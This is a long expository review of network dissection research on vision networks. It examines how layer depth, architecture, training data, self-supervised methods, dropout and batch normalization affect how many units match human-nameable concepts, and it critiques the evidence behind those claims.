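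The layer that matches the most objects can come well before the end of a network. Bau and colleagues also dissected a generator of kitchen pictures, which turns a list of random numbers into an image through 15 convolutional layers. Its fifth layer matched the most objects and parts, with 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material. Because a generator outputs pixels, its final layers probably deal with fine detail, as do the first layers of a classifier, which takes pixels as input.

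### Why later layers match more objects

Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of all four architectures they examined layer by layer: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They explain this trend by composition, as each layer combines patterns from the layer before it. A conv1 filter can respond to an edge or a patch of colour, and a later unit can combine many such responses to detect something like a lampshade on a stand.

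Receptive fields also grow with depth, and a unit can hardly respond to a whole bed if its field covers only a corner of it. In VGG-16, each 3 by 3 filter at this depth widens the largest possible field by 32 pixels, so the field is 132 pixels wide at conv5_1 and 196 at conv5_3, compared with an image width of 224. Every extra layer both adds a step of composition and widens the field, so the VGG-16 counts cannot separate these two explanations.

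The trend also comes partly from Broden's vocabulary, which has few words for edges and other simple patterns. If all 96 units of conv1 were perfect colour detectors, the layer would still have at most 11 unique detectors, one for each colour name. The 2020 list is even less suited to early layers because it has no textures.

The gap between conv1 and conv5 is smaller for human descriptions, which did not come from a fixed list, than for automatic labels. Human descriptions passed the vote for 59% of conv1 units and 76% of conv5 units, a ratio of about 1.3. Raters approved the automatic labels for 22% and 54% of units, a ratio of about 2.5. Much of the apparent difference between early and late layers therefore comes from how well Broden's labels describe what the units respond to.

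### The ranking of architectures

To compare architectures, Zhou and colleagues counted the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of each network. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues had reported the same order in a 2017 comparison that did not include DenseNet. The table also lists each network's depth and the number of units at the end of its convolutional part, both taken from the standard designs.

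| Network | Place by unique detectors | Layers with weights | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 152 | 2,048 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 161 | 2,208 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 16 | 512 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 22 | 1,024 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 8 | 256 |

Both papers cautiously suggest that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability. But the interpretability ranking doesn't quite follow depth, since ResNet-152 ranks above the deeper DenseNet-161 and VGG-16 ranks above the deeper GoogLeNet. The agreement is also weak evidence because only five networks were compared. Eight of the 120 possible rankings, or one in fifteen, agree with depth at least this well.

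A larger problem is that ordering these five networks by depth gives the same result as ordering them by the number of units in the layer, so the ranking supports both explanations equally.

### How layer size affects the count

ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG has the most per unit. The total count favours large layers and the per-unit ratio favours small ones, and in a simple model both effects can be strong.

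Suppose that in every network half of the units are detectors, and that each detector matches one of *K* = 200 concepts at random. With *d* detectors, the expected number of unique detectors is

$$K\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{d}\right]$$

The units in this invented example are equally interpretable whatever the size of the layer, yet the two figures change a great deal:

| Units | Detectors | Unique detectors | Unique detectors as a share of units |
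|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 95 | 37% |
| 512 | 256 | 145 | 28% |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 199 | 10% |

Broden also limits the share directly. With 1,197 concepts and 2,048 units, ResNet-152 could never exceed 58%, while VGG-16 could in principle reach 100%.

Size cannot explain some of the differences between networks. VGG-16 has both a higher count and a higher share than AlexNet, although under the model the smaller network would have the higher share. VGG-16 also matches more concepts than GoogLeNet, although it has half as many units and fewer layers. Something other than size or depth must therefore explain its higher count, but the survey doesn't show what.

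The architectures differ in many ways that could explain their results, such as filter sizes and the connections between layers. ResNet-152 also has a coarser final grid, 7 by 7, so each value stands for a patch 32 pixels wide, about twice as wide as in AlexNet or VGG-16. This should make it harder for its units to overlap well with small objects, which makes ResNet's first place more impressive.

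"Deeper" can refer to a later layer in a network or to a network with more layers. Later layers within one network match more objects, but this does not mean that the last layer of a 152-layer network will match more than the last layer of a 16-layer one. Testing that would require training versions of one architecture that differ only in the number of layers. The MIT group ran a test of this kind for layer width, but not for depth.

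A high rank is also weak evidence about individual units. ResNet and DenseNet have units for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25, a very good score for this method. In GoogLeNet, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues point to one unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids. The method gives each of these units a single label and counts that label towards the total like any other.

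### Places and ImageNet

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. This comparison avoids the problem of layer size when the networks share an architecture. The result also agrees with the human labelling of 2014, and Zhou and colleagues explain both findings by the many objects that make up a scene.

Broden may favour networks trained on Places. Many of its photographs show scenes, and it has 468 scene labels that a scene classifier's units might match. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. A network that distinguishes them well might have separate units for terriers, spaniels and hounds, but all three would match Broden's single label "dog" and count as one unique detector. A test with labels for dog breeds and none for scenes could give a different result, so the number of unique detectors may not be a fair measure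 of how the two kinds of network differ.

A network with fewer unique object detectors does not necessarily have worse features. Among simple classifiers trained on each network's last convolutional layer, those using ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet gave the best results on some collections of object photographs, although this network had fewer unique object detectors than ResNet-152 trained on Places365.

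### Several units for one object

Networks often have several units for the same object. Zhou and colleagues tested whether ResNet-152 detects these objects best. For each object class, they compared the number of units that matched it with the average IoU of those units.

The correlation was 0.08, which they call weak and positive. It is close to zero, since one quantity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other (0.08² = 0.0064). A network with ten units for cars need not contain an especially good one. Each unit could respond to a different view or type of car, as the lamp units of 2014 did with types of lamp, and so miss most of the area labelled "car".

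The highest possible IoU also depends on how much of the images an object covers, which varies a lot between objects. This could hide a real relationship, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat the number of units as a measure of quality.

### Whether larger networks are easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether the larger and more accurate networks of later years had more interpretable units, as they should have if the 2017 ranking had continued. It used human participants instead of a list of concepts. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. A participant who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

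The study covered nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and about 30 participants per unit. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Two were trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions, on 400 million images, compared with about one million in ImageNet.

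Participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network, and most of the differences were not significant. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower. A layer's position had little to do with participants' accuracy, except in the two CLIP networks, whose later layers were easier to interpret. This fits the earlier suspicion about Broden, since the disadvantage of early layers mostly disappears when nobody has to name what a unit responds to.

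The 80% figure applies only to query images with extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks using images with slightly less extreme activations, at the 99th percentile and below, performance dropped sharply. Like the labels from network dissection, people's understanding of a unit fit its strongest responses much better than its ordinary ones.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the image that looked like the weakly activating ones. In the original study, ResNet-50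 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer scored higher relative to these new baselines, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

I find this convincing as a criticism of small differences between networks, but less convincing as a correction of them. The weakly activating images are also evidence about the unit, and someone who uses them well has learned something about it. Colin and colleagues also ran the control on only two of the nine networks, so the order of the other seven is still unknown. The finding that scale brings no large benefit still stands.

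### A test of 835 networks

People can only judge a small sample of units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced human participants with a program that measures how similar two images look.

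For a new image *q*, let Δ(*q*) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If *q*<sup>+</sup> is the image that activates the unit more and *q*<sup>−</sup> the one that activates it less, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+})-\Delta(q^{-})]}}$$

The constant α controls the program's confidence. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had already rated. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

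The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results for single units. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50. New participants did best on the easiest units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the hardest.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, although the early ranking might suggest the opposite. GoogLeNet ranked above the other eight networks from the 2023 study, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, whereas the MIT group had placed it below the ResNet and DenseNet families. The MIT group counted how many Broden concepts a whole layer covers, which favors larger and more varied layers, while the later score is an average over units and doesn't increase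 simply because there are more of them.

The correlation comes from a survey of 835 networks that others had trained, so it does not show that accuracy makes units harder to interpret. The program imitates the choice between two images, so it may share the flaw that Colin and colleagues found in that task.

In one study of six vision transformers, participants looked at example images for a feature and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The features were directions found with sparse autoencoders, not single units. A score of 50 corresponds to chance and 100 is the maximum. A transformer trained on ordinary class labels scored 86. Four networks of similar size trained with more recent methods, two of them on captions, scored between 71 and 80.

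Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between scores and accuracy on ImageNet. However, the correlations they measured were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, and a test on six networks can detect only a very strong relationship. They did find that networks whose features are active in small, confined regions were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar link among single units in 2023 and found nothing reliable, so the link may hold for network averages or autoencoder features but not for single units.

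### Dissecting newer architectures

Few researchers have repeated the original counts on newer networks. Godfrey and colleagues did so in their rotation study and found far fewer detectors in ConvNeXt than in a standard ResNet-50, so newer or more accurate networks do not always have more detectors. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran network dissection on a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but they measured how stable the labels are when the test images change, not how many concepts each network detects.

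The trend across layers has held up better. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examines a ResNet-50 and vision transformers with 12 layers of 768 units each. It labels units with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a unit's responses with words, and counts the different labels in each layer. The labels in the transformers progress from colours in early layers to classes of object in later ones, as in AlexNet. The study keeps only units whose match with their label passes its own threshold, so its counts are not comparable with counts of Broden detectors.

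In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged both single units and sparse autoencoder features in every layer of three kinds of transformer. Deeper layers represented more complex concepts and drew on more of the image. People found the units harder to interpret than the features at every depth. Counting units may therefore miss more of what a transformer has learned than searching over other directions would.

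The effect of training data is the least tested of the earlier results. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) includes a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's object labels, and the transformer's most interpretable units responded to places such as kitchens and highways. That result is surprising if units mainly reflect the classes a network has to tell apart. But these units were selected examples, and a fair test would also need the same transformer trained on Places.

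## Self-supervised and supervised networks compared

A self-supervised network learns without human labels. A program hides or scrambles part of the data, and the network has to recover it, so the original data serve as the correct answer. Researchers proposed many such tasks between 2015 and 2017, hoping that networks would learn features useful for other purposes.

Bau and colleagues dissected ten self-supervised networks in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues raised the number to 12 in their longer paper. Five of the tasks come up repeatedly:

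| Task | Input | What the network has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Colorization | a photograph without its colours | the colours |
| Jigsaw puzzle | shuffled pieces of a photograph | where each piece belongs |
| Tracking | patches that a program has followed through a video | which patches show the same thing |
| Ambient sound | one frame of a video | what kind of sound goes with it |
| Video order | several frames of a video | whether they are in the right order |

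The other tasks included filling in a missing region of a picture and estimating how a camera had moved. Eleven of the networks used AlexNet or a close variant, and one used VGG. The MIT group compared them at conv5 with AlexNets trained on the labels of ImageNet or Places.

### Mostly textures, few objects

The AlexNet trained on Places365 had the largest number of unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues concluded that self-supervised training is much weaker than supervised training on a large labelled dataset at producing interpretable units.

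Counting unique detectors somewhat exaggerates this difference, because Broden has only 47 texture labels for units to match, compared with 584 object labels.

The training images also differed. The networks for tracking, sound and video order learned from video, while the supervised ones learned from photographs. Supervised networks trained on Places and ImageNet have different numbers of detectors, so some of the gap between self-supervised and supervised networks could come from the images rather than the lack of labels.

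A network with few object detectors may also represent objects across several units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a weighted combination of units to mark each Broden concept in an image and compared it with the best single unit. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. At conv5, performance peaked with about 16 units for outlining objects and about eight for parts and materials. If the self-supervised networks spread objects over more units than the supervised ones do, network dissection would underrate them in particular.

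### Whether the task explains the units

The self-supervised networks also differed from one another. Some object and part detectors appeared in the network trained on sound, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognizing people and cars helps to predict what a video sounds like. The jigsaw network had detectors for people's heads, perhaps because it had to align the parts of objects. Texture detectors dominated in the tracking and colorization networks. The colorization network also had head detectors but almost no colour detectors.

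Bau and colleagues proposed that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. This agrees with the 2014 finding that a scene classifier has more units for objects that help distinguish scenes. It also agrees with Owens and colleagues' finding of units selective for objects with characteristic sounds.

Evidence against the hypothesis would be a network that has many units for concepts that don't help with its task, or one that performs well without units for concepts the task clearly requires. To recognise either case, researchers have to establish what the task requires before they look at the units. The 2014 study did something like this by measuring how well each object identified a scene. For the self-supervised networks, the MIT group looked at the detectors first and then suggested how they might be useful. When it found mostly textures, it suggested that textures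 might be good enough for the task.

The colorization network shows why the order matters. Its lack of colour detectors is weak support at best for the hypothesis, because the presence of colour detectors would have looked like strong support. The obvious reason for the lack is that the network's input has no colour, but its task is to predict colours, so one could just as well have expected units for them. For example, a unit could respond to the texture of grass and leaves, and so match "green" in Broden without ever receiving a green pixel. The absence of such units may mean only that conv5 represents the textures from which later layers work out the colours.

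A better test would rank concepts by how much they help with a task and then check whether more units detect the higher-ranked concepts. For the sound network, researchers could measure how well the presence of each object predicts the soundtrack. They would also have to train the networks on the same images.

### Learning from captions

Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on image captioning, using photographs from COCO, a dataset with five human-written captions for each image. The ResNet turned each photograph into features, and a second network used them to write a caption word by word. Both networks started from random weights, so any object detectors in the ResNet could not have come from earlier training on class labels.

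Many object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer of the network trained to write captions. Captions usually name the things in a picture, so recognising objects helps a network write them. This suggests that a network can develop object detectors without a fixed list of classes, as long as the words it learns from refer to objects. However, captions are still human labels, and they give more information than a single class name.

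The experiment doesn't show whether captions work better than class labels, because it didn't include a second ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs with class labels. The self-supervised AlexNets can't serve as that comparison, since they differed in both architecture and training images.

More recent evidence comes from CLIP, which also learns from captions. *From Colors to Classes* compares four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, and labels their units with words from a list of 20,000. CLIP had the largest share of units for objects and machines in most layers. About a quarter of its labelled units in the late layers matched activities, such as golf or cooking, a much larger share than in the other three. This fits the hypothesis about tasks, since captions often describe what people are doing. Broden has no category for activities, so the original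 method could not have found any such units in the COCO network.

### Detectors and accuracy on other datasets

Researchers often reuse a trained network's features for a new task. To test whether networks with more detectors have more useful features, the MIT group trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer. The SVM classifies an image by a weighted sum of these activations. The datasets covered indoor scenes, scenes in general, objects and human actions.

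Networks with more unique object detectors tended to give higher accuracy. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, with the supervised ones ahead on both measures. Two clusters can produce a strong correlation on their own. Suppose the groups are equally large, and that detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each. If the groups' averages are *d* standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation over all the networks is

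$$r=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

For *d* = 3, this gives 0.69. Neither paper reports the correlation within a cluster, which would show whether networks trained in a similar way are more accurate when they have more detectors. The clusters also differ in architecture as well as in their use of labels. The supervised group included large networks such as ResNet-152, while nearly all the self-supervised networks were AlexNets.

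Even a strong correlation within the clusters would not mean that the detectors improve accuracy. Rotating a layer's axes removes most of its unique detectors but leaves the predictions of a linear SVM unchanged, because these depend only on the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. Any correlation must therefore come from something else that affects both the number of detectors and accuracy, such as the training data or the size of the network.

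Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy on a new task depends on how well the detected concepts suit it, as well as on how many there are. Networks trained on Places did better on the scene datasets, and networks trained on ImageNet did better on objects. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 gave the best results on the dataset of 40 human actions, despite having fewer object detectors.

Supervised networks later lost their lead. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020) tested networks as starting points for object detection, which means finding objects in a picture and drawing boxes around them. The best self-supervised networks did better than one trained on class labels. The two clusters therefore describe the methods of 2015 to 2017, not self-supervised training in general.

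### Newer self-supervised methods

Researchers have largely replaced the early tasks with three families of methods. Contrastive methods, such as MoCo and SimCLR, make two altered copies of each image and train the network to give those copies similar outputs and to give different images different outputs. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In self-distillation, which DINO and DINOv2 use, a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that receives a different view of the same image.

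No published study appears to have repeated the 2018 comparison on masked or self-distilled networks by counting Broden detectors in networks with the same architecture and training images. The available results use other measures.

The four transformers in *From Colors to Classes* include an MAE, a DINOv2 and a network trained on class labels. The label-trained network tended to have the largest number of distinct concepts per layer, and the MAE the smallest. In the middle layers, almost half of the MAE's labelled units matched textures and materials. This resembles the 2018 result, and the MAE's training task, filling in hidden parts of an image, is similar to one of the 12 tasks used then.

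DINOv2 is an exception, so self-supervised training evidently doesn't have to produce mostly texture units. In its late layers, a very large share of the labelled units matched plants, animals and other natural things, as in the label-trained network, and units for objects increased steeply in the last layer. Its labels also fitted better, with a mean score of 0.21 compared with 0.17 for each of the other three networks.

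The study cannot show which network has the most interpretable units, because it keeps only the units that score above their own layer's average. That leaves 309 to 331 of the 768 units per layer in every network, whatever their quality. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have had more concepts. The training images also differ. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, and the label-trained network learned from a large version of ImageNet.

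*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a label-trained transformer of the same architecture on 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as cats, fish and furniture. It uses the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a single dimension, the equivalent of a unit, separates one group from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a random image from the group ranks above a random image from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

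| | DINOv2 | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a dimension above 0.70 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Best dimension for primates | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Best dimension for dogs | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Dimensions above 0.70 for primates | 30 | 107 |
| Dimensions above 0.70 for dogs | 0 | 8 |
| Animals, using 50 dimensions together | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The two networks' best single dimensions are about equally good for several groups, but the label-trained network usually has many more good dimensions. The test favours that network because the groups consist of classes it was trained to recognise. An AUC of 0.70 is a modest standard, and the best of several hundred dimensions will exceed 0.5 by chance, especially for a group with few test images.

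### Changing only the share of labels

The closest match to the original comparison is a test of a contrastive network. In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50s on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, varying how many of the labels they used, and then ran network dissection on the last convolutional layer.

Their method extends MoCo. For each photograph, let *s*(*k*) be the scaled similarity between its output and the output for another image *k*. Training reduces

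$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k^+}\sum_{k^-}e^{\,s(k^-)-s(k^+)}\Big)$$

where *k*<sup>+</sup> runs over the images that should match the photograph and *k*<sup>−</sup> over those that should not. Without labels, the only match is another altered copy of the same photograph, and the method is identical to MoCo v2. With labels, other photographs of the same class count as matches too. Dai and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way to predict the class. The detection scores, out of 100, are for finding objects in Pascal photographs.

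| Training | Labels used | Accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0% | 71.1% | 82.5 |
| Contrastive | 10% | 72.0% | 82.6 |
| Contrastive | 30% | 75.1% | 82.8 |
| Contrastive | 60% | 76.2% | 82.9 |
| Contrastive | 100% | 76.4% | 82.8 |
| Ordinary classification | 100% | 76.5% | 81.3 |

The total number of detectors generally rose with the share of labels used, but the contrastive network that used no labels had more detectors than the ordinary classifier, which used them all. The number of unique detectors, the MIT group's preferred measure, showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels are not critical to interpretability.

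This is better evidence about the effect of labels than the 2018 comparison, because the architecture and the images stay the same. It contradicts the earlier conclusion that networks need a large labelled dataset to develop many detectors. But the totals cover every type of concept, so two networks with similar totals could differ in how many object concepts they detect. Training time may also matter, because the contrastive networks made 800 passes through the data, far more than most classifiers do.

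The ordinary classifier had fewer detectors and a lower detection score than the contrastive network trained without labels, but its linear accuracy was more than five points higher. Dai and colleagues suggest that the total number of detectors may indicate how well a network transfers to object detection. This is a reasonable idea to test, but six networks are too few to establish it.

### Accuracy among self-supervised networks

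In a larger survey, *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) looked within the self-supervised group, so any correlation there cannot come from the two clusters of 2018. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters according to a network's output, and trained a linear classifier to predict each photograph's cluster from a list of the objects, scenes, materials and textures in it. If these concepts predict the clusters well, the network groups images in a way that makes sense to people.

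The score is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the concepts *y* reduces uncertainty about the cluster *f<sub>K</sub>*:

$$I(f_K;y)=H(f_K)-H(f_K\mid y)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The table gives it for some of the networks, normalised to a maximum of 100.

| Network | Training | Score | Linear accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v1 | 55.9 | 60.6% |
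| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2, 800 passes | 69.0 | 71.1% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 68.7 | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 71.5 | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | class labels | 83.2 | not given |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 81.5 | 78.2% |
| Vision transformer | class labels | 94.4 | not given |

Among the self-supervised ResNet-50s, networks with more interpretable clusters generally had higher linear accuracy, with exceptions such as DINO. Part of this relationship comes from the test itself, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are among the concepts and are also used to measure accuracy. The same overlap favours the networks trained on class labels.

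The newer methods also depended less on texture. When Laina and colleagues added texture labels to the ImageNet classes, the score for MoCo v1 rose by 1.0 point, but that for MoCo v3 fell by 0.4. MoCo v3 had learned to group images largely by class, although it was trained without class labels.

These clusters describe a whole layer rather than its individual units, and rotating the layer's axes would leave them unchanged. A self-supervised network could therefore score highly on this measure and still have few units that detect a concept a person could name.

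## Retraining one network with a single change

To isolate causes that surveys of existing networks cannot separate, the MIT group also retrained AlexNet several times, changing one thing at a time. The baseline was an AlexNet trained on Places205, and Zhou and colleagues compared it with five variants of the same architecture:

| Variant | Change | Accuracy | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | different random starting weights | about 50.0% each | similar numbers |
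| No dropout | dropout removed from the fully connected layers | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalization | added to every convolutional layer | 50.5% | a marked fall |

Both of the group's papers plot the numbers of detectors in charts and describe only the direction of each change in words.

### Different starting weights

The repeat runs started from different random weights and trained for the same number of steps. They ended with similar numbers of total detectors and unique concepts, so the starting weights don't seem to affect either count much. The repeats also give a rough idea of how much the counts vary by chance, which is needed to judge the other comparisons.

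Networks with similar counts can still detect different things. Two layers could each match 40 objects but share only half of them. Zhou and colleagues connect their result with earlier evidence that many units converge to the same representations in separately trained networks. Brown and colleagues later found that the agreement between such networks was far from perfect.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. The baseline AlexNet uses it only in fc6 and fc7, so removing it affects the convolutional layers indirectly, through the gradients they receive during training. Neither paper explains why removing dropout should lead to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

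In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added dropout to the convolutional layer conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places, turning off a random half of the layer's units for each batch of images. Accuracy fell by 2%, and network dissection found far fewer interpretable units in conv5.

A network could become robust to this kind of dropout in two ways. It could copy its detectors. A single bed detector would be missing in half of the batches, but five copies would all be missing in only about 3% of them (0.5⁵). Or it could spread its information about beds thinly over many units. Copying would reduce the number of unique detectors but not necessarily the total. Spreading should reduce both, so the fall in interpretable units suggests that the network spread its information.

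Other studies suggest that dropout leads to copying. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argue that dropout encourages a network to make just enough copies to withstand losing the fraction of units dropped during training. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that dropout made concepts clearer but more redundant. Its clarity score measures how similar a unit's most activating images are to one another, and its redundancy score measures how closely each unit's concept resembles that of its nearest neighbour. Neither score requires a match with Broden. The effect of dropout probably depends on which layer it acts on, so "dropout" alone is too vague a description of the change.

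### What batch normalization computes

Batch normalization puts the values of each unit on a standard scale during training. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to make training faster. An image classifier that used it matched the original network's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Let *z<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *p*) be the weighted sum that unit *k* computes at position *p* of image *x*, before ReLU. The method takes the mean μ<sub>k</sub> and variance σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> of these sums over all positions in all images of a batch. For a conv5 unit and a batch of 256 images, that is 43,264 values. It then computes

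$$y_k(x,p)=\gamma_k\,\frac{z_k(x,p)-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

and ReLU acts on the result. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ<sub>k</sub> and β<sub>k</sub>, so the network can still choose each unit's scale and offset.

After training, batch normalization uses fixed values in place of the batch's mean and variance. It then multiplies each unit's sum by one constant and adds another, and both constants can be absorbed into the filter's weights. The result is an ordinary convolutional layer with the same output, so batch normalization doesn't let the trained layer compute anything new.

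The step doesn't directly change a unit's label either. As long as γ<sub>k</sub> is positive, the step preserves the order of the unit's values, and network dissection uses only the locations of the highest 0.5% of them. The number of detectors must therefore fall because training with batch normalization produces different weights.

### The rotation explanation

Bau and colleagues offer what they call an intuition for the fall. They suggest that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, removing differences in scale and letting the network rotate its axes easily during training. The result might resemble their random rotation of conv5, which removed most of that layer's unique detectors.

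Whitening transforms a set of variables so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The covariance matrix of whitened activations *z* is the identity matrix *I*, and for any rotation *Q*

$$\text{Cov}(Qz)=Q\,I\,Q^{T}=I$$

Whitened activations stay whitened when the axes are rotated. If batch normalization really whitened a layer, its variances and correlations would therefore give no reason to prefer the unit axes to any others.

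Batch normalization does not remove correlations between units. Ioffe and Szegedy chose to normalize each unit separately because full whitening required too much computation. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes normalizing each unit from whitening. Suppose two normalized units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the variances to 1.8 and 0.2, so the two sets of axes are easy to tell apart.

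This objection is weaker when units are almost uncorrelated, because normalizing them separately then nearly whitens them. ReLU raises a more general problem because, as Godfrey and colleagues proved, the only changes of axes that can pass through it without losing information are reorderings and positive rescalings of the units. Dividing a unit's values by their spread is such a rescaling, so the unit axes remain special.

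These arguments show that batch normalization doesn't itself rotate the axes. But the MIT group's claim was about training, which might still produce mixed axes more easily when every unit has the same scale.

Results from other networks make this less likely. ResNets use batch normalization throughout, yet Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating a standard ResNet-50 reduced its share of detectors. If training had already scrambled the axes, another rotation should have made little difference. In the MIT group's own ranking, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, which also uses batch normalization. These ranks show that a network with batch normalization can still match many concepts. They don't show that batch normalization helps, because both networks also have very large final layers and might have had even more detectors without batch normalization.

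Huang and colleagues tested a form of whitening that rotates the activations and can swap the axes from one batch to the next. A four-layer network trained this way on handwritten digits did about as badly as random guessing. When they added a second rotation to restore the original axes, training was faster than without whitening. The AlexNet with batch normalization reached 50.5% accuracy, so its axes can't have changed so abruptly between batches, though they may have drifted slowly.

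Researchers could test the explanation directly by rotating conv5 of the AlexNet with batch normalization. If the layer's axes were already close to random, the number of detectors should hardly change. Researchers could also search for the rotation that gives the most detectors. If batch normalization only rotated a good set of axes, this search should recover roughly as many detectors as the baseline has. The MIT papers report neither test.

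*Selectivity considered harmful* trained networks to have less class-selective units, then used a similar search to look for combinations of units that were still highly selective. It found that selectivity had fallen overall instead of just moving from single units to combinations of them. Batch normalization could likewise reduce concept detection overall, not just in single units.

### Later tests of batch normalization

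Morcos and colleagues provide independent evidence that batch normalization makes units less specialized. They trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without. They measured class selectivity with the index described earlier, which compares a unit's mean activations for its preferred class and for the others. The networks with batch normalization had substantially lower selectivity and kept more of their accuracy as the researchers removed more units.

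A unit with lower class selectivity isn't necessarily harder to interpret. Six of CIFAR-10's classes are animals and four are vehicles. The table compares two hypothetical units that output 1 for the classes they detect and 0 for the rest. It gives each unit's selectivity and the mutual information between its output and the class.

| Unit | Class selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to trucks | 1.0 | 0.47 bits |
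| Responds to all four vehicle classes | 0.5 | 0.97 bits |

The vehicle unit is half as selective, but it has an obvious name and carries about twice as much information about the class. Morcos and colleagues also found lower selectivity and higher mutual information under batch normalization. They caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as textures or parts. Their result therefore doesn't confirm the fall in Broden detectors.

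The 2018 ablation study came closer to the original experiment. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places, and its accuracy was similar to the baseline's. They removed one unit at a time and recorded how much accuracy the worst-affected scene class lost. These losses were smaller with batch normalization, which suggests that each unit carried less information specific to a class. But the research groups overlap and the architecture is the same, and the study reports network dissection results only for the network with dropout in conv5.

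Freiesleben overstates the evidence on dropout when he reads this literature as showing that both batch normalization and dropout reduce selectivity without reducing performance. Morcos and colleagues, whom he cites, compared selectivity with and without batch normalization, but for dropout they measured only how well networks performed when units were removed. In the MIT group's experiment, dropout in the fully connected layers was associated with more object detectors.

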